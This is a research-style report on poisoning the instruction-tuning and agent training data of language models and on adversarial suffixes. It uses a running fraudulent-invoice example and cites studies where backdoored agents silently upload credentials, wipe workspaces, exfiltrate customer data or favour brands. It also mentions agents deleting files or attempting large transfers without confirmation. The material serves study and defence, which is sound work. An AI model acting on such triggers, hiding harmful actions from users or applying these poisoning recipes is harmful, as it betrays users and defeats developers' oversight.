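# Poisoned Instruction Tuning and Adversarial Suffixes as Attacks on Language Model Agents

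## What are data poisoning and adversarial suffixes, and where do they strike an agent?

Data poisoning and adversarial suffixes are two ways to make a language model produce output that an attacker has chosen. In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples to the training data that change how the finished model behaves. An adversarial suffix is text, found by an automated search, that makes the chosen output more likely when someone adds it to an ordinary input. It does not change the model itself. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and issues tool calls, commands or control decisions. Either attack can therefore make an agent send a payment to the wrong account, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

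### The agent loop

Most agents follow a pattern called ReAct, which interleaves reasoning with action. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) describe it in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. A system message sets out the agent's role and tools, and the user gives it a task. The model then writes out its reasoning about the current state, picks a tool and fills in the arguments. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation as an observation. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or a stopping condition ends it. The model bases each action on the whole history, which after a few steps may include web pages, emails and files that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

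A chat template, a formatting rule that differs from model to model, joins the system message, the user's request and the tool outputs into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Special markers show where each message starts and stops, and are the only separation between them. The model processes text inside an email through the same attention mechanism as the developer's instructions.

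Databases that use SQL, the standard query language, once had a similar weakness. Engineers fixed it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never runs a user's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find one.

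Developers can teach a model to rank the sources of its input by authority. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise the ranking described in several vendors' documents. The provider's system prompt is near the top, followed by the application developer's prompt and then the user's message, while tool outputs, web pages and retrieved documents have no authority. However, the model only learns this ranking as a norm, and nothing enforces it. The same survey cites measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data.

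### How a model becomes an agent

The model acquires such norms, and most of its other habits, in stages. In pretraining, it first learns to predict the next token on enormous amounts of text, much of it scraped from the internet. Instruction tuning then trains it on a far smaller and cleaner set of instructions with good responses. In the example pipeline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), reinforcement learning comes last. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns from their choices to predict which output people prefer, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

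For an agent, the instruction-tuning data include training records, which are sequences of observations and actions from completed tasks. According to *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), some developers download these records or buy them from vendors, and some pay people to perform the tasks. Increasingly, developers record a strong "teacher" model as it uses websites and tools, then train a cheaper "student" model on the results. Outsiders can influence the data in each of these cases.

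### Decision points and critical tasks

A decision point is a step at which the agent picks an action with consequences, such as paying, deleting, sending data or braking. Many other steps in the loop do little harm when they go wrong. For example, an agent that opens the wrong file can open another. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places the decision point at a "commitment point" after the model has proposed an action and before the software executes it. Past that moment, nobody can withdraw the effect. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, whose false statements a user can still correct. An agent's error changes an outside system, and the agent's later steps build on that change.

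A critical task is one in which a single wrong action can cause serious or irreversible harm. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents hold back when they should, reports failures on such tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash permanently deleted everything in a documents folder, including an archive it had just made, without asking for confirmation. In another task, only a lack of funds stopped a transfer of five million dollars. No attacker was involved in either case, so defenders cannot count on the model's own caution to stop a harmful action once an attacker has brought it to the commitment point.

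### One invoice, two attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test environment in which agents work with simulated email, messaging, travel and banking tools. One of its banking tasks asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and one of its attacker goals is to move money to the attacker's account. Yan and colleagues use a similar case, which will serve as a running example. A user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The agent opens the invoice, finds the amount and proposes a transfer. The invoice may legitimately supply the amount, but the recipient has to come from the user. An attacker who wants the money sent to account C needs to change only the recipient argument in the transfer call.

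With data poisoning, the attack starts before the invoice exists. The attacker slips records into the training data in which a certain phrase appears in a document and the agent then pays the attacker's account. The phrase is the trigger, and the learned reaction is a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues write the result as a policy (a rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action) with a switch in it:

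π(o) = π†(o) if the trigger t occurs in o, and π*(o) otherwise.

Here o is the observation, π† the malicious policy and π* the normal one. The invoice now only needs to contain the phrase, which could pass for a reference line or a footer. It does not mention account C or contain any instructions. Someone reading the invoice would find nothing wrong with it, and the agent still pays every other invoice correctly.

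An attacker can use an optimised string against a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker puts a request to pay account C on the invoice and adds text that a search program selected because it makes the model more likely to comply. Strictly speaking, an adversarial suffix comes at the end of the input, but optimised text can also go elsewhere. Hofer and colleagues placed it on both sides of the request. Depending on the search method, the text looks like random characters or reads like an official notice. Either way, the invoice contains text that does not belong there, unlike the invoice in the poisoned case.

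A backdoor also lasts longer than the string. It stays in the model's weights and so is present in every deployment of the model, while the string takes effect when an agent reads that invoice.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Much of the research on automated search for such strings concerns jailbreaking, and its results do not automatically apply to the invoice example. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce content it has learned to withhold. In the prompt injections that matter most for agents, a third party attacks a user who has made an ordinary request. These are called indirect prompt injections because the attacker's text arrives through a document, web page or tool output. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the user's message field to override the developer's instructions.

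Damianakis and Psounis distinguish jailbreaks from injections a little differently. They define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to obtain forbidden content, and its target, which is the model's safety training. They define an injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Under these definitions the categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model that no developer has given any instructions is only a jailbreak.

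The transfer to account C resembles the support bot example. Paying accounts is a banking agent's job, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection. Damianakis and Psounis define a prompt injection as text that the model treats as an instruction with high authority. But a trigger need not be an instruction, so a search of the poisoned invoice for hidden commands could find nothing.

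Backdoors can serve jailbreakers too. NIST mentions triggers that switch off a model's refusals for any request that contains them.

### What the attacker has to be able to do

NIST sorts attackers by what they control: training data, the model, resources the model will read, or only the ability to send queries. It classifies attackers' knowledge of the model's internals separately. The search methods an attacker can use to optimise a string depend on that knowledge.

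| The attacker can | Attack this allows | On the invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write to training data | Data poisoning | Supplies records in which the trigger precedes a payment to account C |
| Publish a model | A base model with a backdoor already in it | Releases the weights and waits for a developer to build a banking agent on them |
| Write to content the agent reads | Indirect prompt injection, or delivery of a trigger | Sends the invoice |
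| Query the model | Search by trial and error ("black-box") | Tries wordings until one works |
| Hold the model's weights | Search guided by the model's gradients ("white-box"), as in GCG, the standard method | Computes the string on private hardware |

Each attack usually requires two of these abilities. A poisoner needs to influence the training and then get the trigger in front of the agent, unless the trigger is a situation that comes up anyway. Someone using an optimised string needs queries or weights to find it, and a place to put it. An attacker with neither query access to the target model nor its weights can run the search on a different model and hope that the string transfers.

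An attacker who controls a single web page can also use a prompt injection to poison training data. If a teacher model is collecting training records on the open web, the attacker can plant an injection on that page. The teacher follows it, the record of its actions enters the student's training data, and the student learns a backdoor from what began as a one-off injection. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. Their attacker needs to know what observations look like and which actions the agent can take, which is often public, but never directly accesses the training set or the weights.

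The difficulty of an attack also depends on how much the attacker knows about the task. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the exact request and the files involved from one who knows only the kind of target, such as an email assistant. The second attacker must find a string that works across many requests. Most people who send fraudulent invoices would presumably be in this position.

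### How researchers measure success

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo computes it with ordinary code that checks afterwards whether the money moved in the simulated bank. It doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

The attack success rate should be read alongside the task success rate, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes correctly, because a model that can't complete users' tasks often can't complete the attacker's either. In AgentDojo's original 2024 results, the model Command-R+ carried out the attacker's goal in about 1% of cases, but it completed only a quarter of the users' tasks. GPT-4o completed 69% of ordinary tasks and carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of cases. Capability alone doesn't determine how vulnerable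 a model is, though. Claude 3 Opus did nearly as well as GPT-4o on ordinary tasks, and the same attack succeeded against it only 11% of the time.

Evaluating a backdoor also requires measuring how often it activates without the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often the model behaves normally, calling this "clean accuracy" when the trigger is absent and "near-trigger accuracy" when the input contains a phrase that resembles the trigger. An agent that sent one ordinary invoice in twenty to account C would soon fail its developer's tests, while one that reacts only to the exact phrase passes them with a normal task success rate.

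These figures are all averages over single attempts, and an attacker may be able to send more than one invoice. The best attack that Hofer and colleagues ran against GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7% of trials. But for 30% of the combinations of user task and attacker goal, at least one of four separate attempts at building and testing an injection succeeded. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes a similar test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five attacker goals. With 25 attempts at each goal, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so some goals must have been much harder to reach than others. NIST recommends reporting each goal separately for this reason, and because the goals differ so much in the damage they do. For example, one goal was to send an innocuous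 email, while another was to steal and delete the user's largest files and then demand a ransom.

Low attack success rates deserve the same suspicion. Anthropic, which gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment when testing its browser agent, wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a case in which all 6,000 attempts had failed, but still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. Zero successes in 6,000 attempts puts the true rate below about 0.05%, but only for attempts like those already made, and Willison was worried about an attacker with a better method.

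## How does poisoned instruction data plant a behaviour that waits for a trigger?

Instruction tuning changes a model's weights so that the responses in the training set become more probable. It treats poisoned examples and ordinary ones alike. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, write the quantity that training reduces, called the loss, as a sum over both kinds:

L(θ) = Σ_clean ℓ(θ; x, y) + λ · Σ_poisoned ℓ(θ; x̃, y*)

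Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an instruction and y for a good response. A poisoned example pairs an instruction that contains the trigger, x̃, with the response the attacker wants, y*. The function ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the example's response a low probability. The factor λ sets how heavily the poisoned examples count, and is 1 for an attacker who slips examples into someone else's dataset.

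The clean examples confine y* to inputs with the trigger; the formula itself contains no rule that does so. We can see how the clean examples do this in a model with only two parameters.

### A model with two weights

Suppose an agent can either pay an invoice correctly or produce a bad output, such as a payment to account C. Let p be the probability of the bad output, and let its log-odds be

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w·t

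where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The number b sets how often the agent goes wrong on ordinary invoices, and w is what the trigger adds. This is a cut-down version of the linear classifier from which Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, derived their attack.

The training set has N clean examples, all with t = 0 and a good output, and M poisoned ones with t = 1 and the bad output. The loss is then

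L = N·log(1 + e^b) + M·log(1 + e^−(b+w))

and w appears only in the second term. Each pass of gradient descent raises w by the step size η times M·(1 − p₁), where p₁ is the probability of the bad output when the trigger is present. That amount is always positive. The weight climbs quickly while the model still finds the attacker's response unlikely, and slows down as the model learns it. The clean examples never push w back, because t is 0 in all of them. They do push b down, against the poisoned examples, which push it up. Clean data therefore helps to hide the backdoor, by keeping the bad output away from ordinary inputs.

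To put numbers in, let b stay at −7, which makes the bad output happen about 0.09% of the time without the trigger. Let w start at 0 and η be 0.01. Ten passes over the data give these results:

| Poisoned examples | Chance of the bad output when the trigger is present |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 200 | 93% |

In this calculation, a hundred poisoned examples have the same effect among a thousand clean ones as among a million, which suggests why their number can matter more than their share. The calculation assumes that the developer makes a fixed number of passes over the dataset, so the model trains on each poisoned example equally often whatever the dataset's size. If the developer fixes the number of training steps instead, adding clean examples makes the model train on the poisoned ones less often, and their share matters again.

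None of the instruction-tuning studies below varied the amount of clean data while keeping the poison constant, so the evidence for the claim at this stage of training comes mostly from the toy model. Souly and colleagues made that comparison for pretraining and found that the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant.

### What the toy leaves out

In a real dataset, some clean examples may also contain the trigger. If C of them do, they push w down, and it settles where p₁ = M / (M + C). In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned a model so that it spoke ill of a certain politician, then mixed in unbiased answers about the same person. With no added clean answers, 44.5% of the model's replies about the politician were negative. With half as many clean answers as poisoned ones, the formula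 predicts that the attack keeps 67% of its strength, and it kept 65%. With equal numbers, the formula predicts 50%, and the attack kept 48%. With twice as many clean answers, the formula predicts 33%, and the attack kept 29%.

The close match may be partly luck. In a parallel experiment, where the attacker aimed to insert a harmless line of code into Python programs, the effect fell much faster than the formula predicts. With twice as much clean Python as poisoned Python, the line appeared in 1.2% of answers, down from 29.3%. Clean examples of the right kind still weaken the attack, so an attacker will prefer a trigger that is rare in the developer's own data.

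The toy model also gives the trigger its own weight, whereas a language model represents a phrase with weights it uses for similar phrases too. Parts of the trigger, or phrases close to it, can therefore set off the backdoor to some extent. The toy model doesn't cover whether a behaviour learned on one task appears on another, which was the main question in the early experiments on instruction tuning.

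### Changed labels and natural-looking poison

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of roughly 500 examples each, half about sentiment and half about toxic language. They poisoned five of the ten so that the model would judge any text containing a trigger, the name of a film character, as positive. They then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen tasks absent from the training data. With 100 poisoned examples in training, the model misjudged 92.8% of these texts, and its accuracy on ordinary text did not suffer.

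Wan and colleagues chose the poisoned examples using a bag-of-words approximation, which treats a text as a list of word counts and ignores word order. In such a model, an example changes the trigger's weight most if it contains the trigger many times and the model gives the attacker's label a low probability. They searched for texts that scored well on both criteria, using a separate language model to estimate that probability. Compared with this search, choosing examples at random worked better on unseen sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but much worse on unseen toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%).

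The 92.8% came from changed-label (dirty-label) poison, in which a hostile text carries the label "positive". A person checking the data could spot the wrong label. In natural-looking (clean-label) poison, every label is correct, and the attacker relies on choosing which examples to include. This lowered the success rate to 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. The toy model explains the gap, because the push on w is proportional to 1 − p₁, which is close to 1 when the label contradicts the text and small when the text already justifies the label.

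In another experiment, the same team tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the trigger appeared. They put poisoned examples in some of the 756 training tasks and tested the model on 119 others. With 756 poisoned examples concentrated in two tasks, scores on the unseen tasks dropped by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1-point drop in an unpoisoned model. When they divided the same number of examples among 36 tasks, scores dropped by 43 to 46 points. The number of poisoned examples is therefore an incomplete measure of the danger if the attacker wants the behaviour to carry over to new tasks.

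The effect of model size also depended on the attack's goal. In the sentiment experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice as vulnerable as the smallest one, but in the second experiment, the largest model was the most robust.

### The instruction as the trigger

An attacker can also change only the instruction, leaving the texts and their labels as they are. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) did this to about 1% of the training examples in *Instructions as Backdoors*. To get a plausible replacement instruction, they showed ChatGPT six examples with the labels flipped and asked what instruction could have produced those answers. After training, the new instruction made the model give the attacker's label in 95.4% of cases on average across four classification datasets. The lowest rate was 88.5%, on a dataset of emotions in tweets. Of five established methods that put the trigger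 in the text and also kept the labels correct, the best averaged 46%.

Xu and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuned models attend more to instructions than to the material that follows. Their results are at least as strong evidence that the size of the change matters. Inserting rare words into an instruction worked only about 22% of the time, while replacing the whole instruction with an irrelevant sentence worked 80% of the time. Replacing the instruction also removes the question the model would otherwise answer, which may leave it with little besides the trigger to respond to.

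The backdoor carried over to fifteen other datasets. It also survived further training on clean data from a different task, with success rates still between 74% and 100%. It was weaker in a version of Llama 2 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. On the hate speech dataset, for example, the success rate was 45.6% in that version and 83.3% in the base model.

Someone who sends a fraudulent invoice controls the document but not the agent's instructions. The lower figures for triggers in the text therefore apply to that attacker, provided the poisoned examples must keep their correct labels. An attacker who writes whole training records can pair the trigger with any response, as in the changed-label experiments.

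### Poison written by another model

Most instruction data consists of open-ended requests with many acceptable responses, unlike sentiment datasets, which have right answers. Shu, Wang and colleagues showed in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) how to poison instruction data with a pipeline called AutoPoison. It takes a normal instruction, adds a request, such as to mention a particular brand, and has GPT-3.5 write the response. It then removes the added request and pairs the original instruction with the slanted response. The response still answers the original instruction fluently, and in the brand example its only oddity is the brand name.

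Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 4.9 for the poisoned responses, compared with 3.9 for clean data and 7.4 for responses with the brand name inserted at random. The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of 52,000 examples. As that share rose, the model mentioned the brand in more of its answers, and larger models in the OPT family learned the behaviour more readily. A second version of the attack trained models to refuse harmless requests with plausible excuses.

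AutoPoison has no trigger and affects all inputs. In the toy model, it raises b, and every clean example lowers b again. That would explain why it has less effect than the same amount of poison tied to a condition. Yan and colleagues compared the two approaches, using 520 poisoned examples for each. AutoPoison produced negative replies about the politician 10.5% of the time, while poison that consisted entirely of questions about that person produced them 44.5% of the time.

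### A topic as the trigger

Yan and colleagues call their method virtual prompt injection because the poisoned model behaves as if someone had added a sentence to the user's request. The model should behave this way when a request is on the chosen topic, as if the sentence came at the end of the request, and respond normally otherwise. To make the poisoned data, the researchers used ChatGPT to write questions on the topic, had an older OpenAI model answer them with the extra sentence attached, and then removed the sentence from the questions.

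Yan and colleagues attacked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model with 52,000 training examples. With 26 poisoned examples, the share of negative replies about the politician rose from 0% to 26%, and with 52 it rose to 40%. Using more than about 520 made no further difference. They think this is because some requests, such as one to list someone's achievements, leave no room for a negative answer. For nine other public figures, the share of negative replies rose by at most 1.5 percentage points.

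If the trigger is a topic, the attacker doesn't have to insert it into a prompt, because ordinary users raise the topic themselves. The poisoned data also contains no odd string for an inspector to find. But the developer's own data may cover the same topic, and those clean examples would then counteract the poisoned ones.

### Several triggers in one model

In the toy model, a second trigger would have its own weight, so poisoning one trigger would not affect the other. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, found a similar result in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They repeated the changed-label experiment with three two-word names as triggers and 150 poisoned examples for each. Each trigger's success rate alongside the others was within roughly two percentage points of its rate alone. In Llama 3.2,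 for example, one name's success rate was 89.5% alone and 88.2% with the others. The baseline is about 20%, the rate at which a name that was not in the poison produced the wrong answer.

Similar triggers do interact. The researchers picked extra names whose embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, were close to those of the original. Training on all of these triggers made the backdoor more likely to work when the trigger was altered. Inserting twenty words between the trigger's two words cut the success rate from 87% to 44% when the model was trained on a single trigger, but the rate was still 86% with similar extra triggers. With dissimilar extra triggers it was 46%, so the larger amount of poison does not explain the result. A developer who searched incoming documents for the exact phrase would miss these variants.

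### Automated attacks and a benchmark for them

By 2025, attackers could leave the design of the trigger to a language model agent. In AutoBackdoor, the agent proposes a trigger phrase that suits the topic, writes the poisoned examples, revises or discards those that look unnatural, and then starts the fine-tuning run. One attack takes about 21 minutes on a single graphics processor and costs about two cents in calls to a commercial model.

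With 200 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones, the attack made Llama 3.1 recommend a chosen brand 96% of the time. Handcrafted triggers worked just as well but were easier to detect. A GPT-4 judge flagged 5–8% of the agent's poisoned prompts, 40–70% of those from subtler handcrafted methods, and nearly all of those with rare words as triggers. The brand result probably overstates the attack's effect, because the trigger was the general category the brand belongs to, and an unpoisoned model might often name the same company. Other tasks were harder. Qwen 2.5 stated a planted falsehood in 63% of trials with 200 poisoned examples. A model that Li and colleagues trained to write glowing peer reviews did so at most 56% of the time, even when half of its training data was poisoned.

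*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests how much depends on such choices. The team fine-tuned twelve open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, each on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The trigger is a kind of task, such as writing a piece from a title, rather than a special phrase. When given that kind of task, the poisoned model is meant to work a certain year, animal, place or person into the text. Eleven of the twelve models did this more than 70% of the time under the attack design that worked best on each. The average over all designs was 38.8%, which is a better guide to what an attacker could expect without trying many designs first. On other tasks, the planted content appeared in about 0.5% of outputs, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average.

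Repeating a fixed item within each poisoned response raised the success rate most, from 26.0% with one mention to 57.7% with five. The models could also learn a rule instead of a specific string. When ten poisoned examples contained seven different years in total, the models later used 39 different years on average, most of which had not appeared in the poisoned examples. But with people's names, they mostly repeated the few they had seen.

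Two features of the design limit what follows from these numbers. First, the clean data contained no examples of the target task, and in the toy model nothing pushes w back under that condition. A developer fine-tuning a model for invoices would have plenty of clean invoices. Second, the success rate depended heavily on the training method. It averaged 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but only 4.7% when the researchers fully fine-tuned three of the models, updating all their weights. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to dilution of the poison across many more parameters, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning. In the toy model, a step size ten times smaller has the same effect as removing nine out of ten poisoned examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of dilution from that of the lower learning rate.

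### From text to actions

For an agent, it matters who has to supply the trigger, and the studies differ on this.

| What sets off the behaviour | Who supplies it | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A name in the text (Wan and colleagues) | Anyone whose text the model reads | 92.8% with changed labels, 55.6% with correct ones |
| A particular instruction (Xu and colleagues) | Whoever writes the instruction | 95.4% on average |
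| A topic (Yan and colleagues) | Ordinary users | 44.5% negative replies, up from 0% |
| A kind of task (Sun and colleagues) | Ordinary users | 38.8% on average |

These rates all measure how often a model produced a piece of text, whether a label, an opinion, a brand name or a line of code. To make a fraudulent payment, an agent would have to call the right tool and put the exact account number in the recipient field. Getting the number exactly right is probably not much of an obstacle, since Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to output strings of random-looking characters when it saw the poisoned instruction, and it did so about 94% of the time.

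Length may be a bigger obstacle. In *PoisonForge*, the average success rate fell from 33.7% for outputs of 100 words to 11.4% for outputs of 1,000 words. Li and colleagues suspect that long papers weakened the trigger in their peer-review experiment. An agent's history can be far longer than those outputs or papers, and the payment may come near the end of it. Position also seems to matter. When Sun and colleagues put the planted year in the first fifth of each 1,000-word poisoned response, the success rate in one model rose from 13% to 46%. An attacker who can choose where the bad action occurs in a training record might therefore offset some of the effect of length.

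The invoice task also leaves the model little freedom, since the user has already named account B. Success in *PoisonForge* was lowest, at 12.3%, in the task where the model had to build a story around given facts. In the classifiers of Wan and colleagues, however, the trigger overrode text that plainly called for a different answer. But those models only had to give a single answer. None had to open a file, read the result and go on to make a payment, and none of the tests measured whether a poisoned model could still complete ordinary multi-step tasks like this.

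## Can poisoned training records make an agent take a harmful action mid-task?

Poisoned training records can make an agent take a harmful action partway through a task and then finish the task as the user expected. Researchers have shown this in simulated shops, websites and file systems, using open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. The attacks needed between a few dozen and about a thousand poisoned records, depending on the experiment.

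### How a record teaches one harmful step

For a training record that starts with a user's request q, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the probability that a model reproduces the actions as a product with one factor per step:

P = π(a₁ | q) · π(a₂ | q, a₁, o₁) · … · π(a_N | q, a₁ … a_N−1, o₁ … o_N−1)

Here aᵢ is the model's reasoning and action at step i, and oᵢ is the resulting observation. Fine-tuning raises this probability by lowering the sum of the factors' negative logarithms. Each action has its own term in that sum, so an attacker can change one action without altering the rest of the record. The observations serve only as context, so the model learns to respond to them but not to produce them.

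Boisvert and colleagues, whose switching policy appeared earlier, pair each observation with the action that responds to it. They write a poisoned record as

τ† = {(o₁, a₁), …, (o†, a†), …, (o_T, a_T)}

where o† is an ordinary-looking observation that contains the trigger and a† is the attacker's action. In the banking example, o† would be the invoice with the trigger phrase and a† the payment to account C. The trigger comes immediately before the harmful action, however many steps came earlier. This may be why the length of an agent's history has been less of an obstacle than the experiments with long texts suggested.

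The rest of a poisoned record shows the agent completing the user's task, so the model learns to continue the task after the harmful action. It can also learn not to mention the action. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) made a poisoned copy of each of a set of conversations in which an agent runs commands for a programmer. In the copies, the system date falls in a certain year, and the agent uploads the user's credentials alongside running the command the user needs. The agent's reply is unchanged from the clean version, so it doesn't mention the upload.

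With randomness in the output turned off, the trained models made the upload in at least 99.6% of requests containing the trigger date, and none of their replies mentioned the upload. The original 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, given the same call and its result in their history, mentioned it in more than 90% of replies. The trained models copied this silence from the replies in the training records, and nothing in the basic training rewarded it.

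Actions that end the task need a different kind of training record. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to delete everything in their workspace. This leaves no task to finish, so they cut each record off after the deletion command and added a final turn in which the agent stops. They argue that without that turn, the model might issue the command repeatedly.

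### The first experiments on agents

In the 2024 paper *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters for three kinds of work. An agent that administered a computer learned to download and run a malicious program when the user's command contained a trigger. A web-browsing agent learned to click an invisible button, and a shopping agent learned to buy a particular product whenever it came across that product. With at most 500 poisoned examples, the attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time for every combination of model, task and training method. The agents never took the harmful action when the trigger was absent.

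The five hundred poisoned examples made up a large share of the training data. Wang and colleagues put the share at 50%, but their main figures for one model are identical to those they list under 100% in a separate comparison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence that the attack needs few examples, not that it works when only a tiny fraction of the data is poisoned. When 20% of the examples were poisoned, the attack on the computer administrator succeeded in 35% of cases with one training method and 100% with another.

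Yang and colleagues tested whether it matters where the trigger appears. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several agent tasks, including about 350 shopping records, and added up to 50 poisoned records in which the agent favours one brand of sports shoe. The trigger is a user's request for sports shoes in one version of the attack, and the brand's appearance in the results of a normal search by the agent in the other.

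| Poisoned records | Success with the trigger in the request | Success with the trigger in an observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

Unpoisoned models chose the brand in this way 0% of the time in the first test and 7–9% in the second. The figures for observations are the ones relevant to the invoice.

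In another experiment, Yang and colleagues changed only an intermediate step, leaving the agent's final answer correct. They trained a tool-using agent on records that favoured one of three translation services, and the agent then used that service more often. Users still got their translations, so checking the final answer would not reveal the attack, but whoever ran the service could read every text sent to it. They also tested an existing backdoor detector on the two shopping attacks. The detector looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity. When set to reject 5% of clean cases, it missed 83% to 100% of the poisoned ones.

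### Leaking a customer's data

Boisvert and colleagues used two harder benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer service for a shop, looking up and changing orders while it talks to a simulated customer. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on working copies of websites. The attacker wants the agent to send the customer's personal details, or the user's goal, to an outside server. An attempt counts as successful only if the agent sends the data to the attacker's address.

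For τ-Bench, a 72-billion-parameter teacher model produced 4,000 training examples from successful conversations. The researchers inserted a trigger resembling a routine notice into some tool results and followed it with the call that leaks the data. For WebArena, they used a public set of 45,000 pairs of observations and actions. They copied some of these pairs, hid a passage of ordinary prose in each copied page as the trigger, and replaced the action. They kept the originals in the dataset, so the model saw the same page with and without the trigger.

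The third version of their paper, from March 2026, gives these results:

| Benchmark | Poisoned examples | Share of the clean data | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect.

Boisvert and colleagues report that poisoned agents complete about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data. On τ-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of tasks before fine-tuning and 41.7% after clean fine-tuning. With 200 poisoned examples it completed 35.4%, and with 2,000 it completed 39.1%. The six-point gap between clean training and training with 200 poisoned examples could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points. A developer would have no model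 trained on clean data to compare with, and would see only that fine-tuning had improved the model.

Some of these agents were weak even after fine-tuning. In the same comparison on WebArena, fine-tuning with poisoned data raised task success from 0.6% to about 17%, so the agent still failed about five tasks out of six. An attack can succeed even on an agent this weak, because the agent only needs to see the trigger and make one call.

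Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples on τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against a 3-billion-parameter model and 99.7% of the time against models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With five times as many poisoned examples, it also succeeded 99.7% of the time against the smallest model.

The wording of the trigger made a large difference. On WebArena, at a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time when the trigger was a 100-token passage of natural text, but 8.4% of the time when it was a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length. Poisoning 25% instead increased the random string's success to 59%, but cut the agent's task success from 21.6% to 11.4%. Boisvert and colleagues think random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. Length had no clear effect, though a 500-token natural passage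 did slightly worse, at 90.9%. An attacker therefore has little reason to use an odd string that a person checking the data would notice.

### How many poisoned records does it take?

Later work suggests that the jump from 1% to 97% between 80 and 100 examples may not mark a fixed threshold. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. In one setting, four runs ended with almost the same training loss but success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. If τ-Bench behaves similarly, the jump could occur at a different number of examples in another run.

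These experiments also provide the comparison missing from the studies of instruction tuning on text. Clean data did not dilute the poison. With fewer than 750 examples, the backdoor failed to install even when poison made up 49% of the data, and the poisoned share did not predict which runs would succeed. These results agree with the two-weight model.

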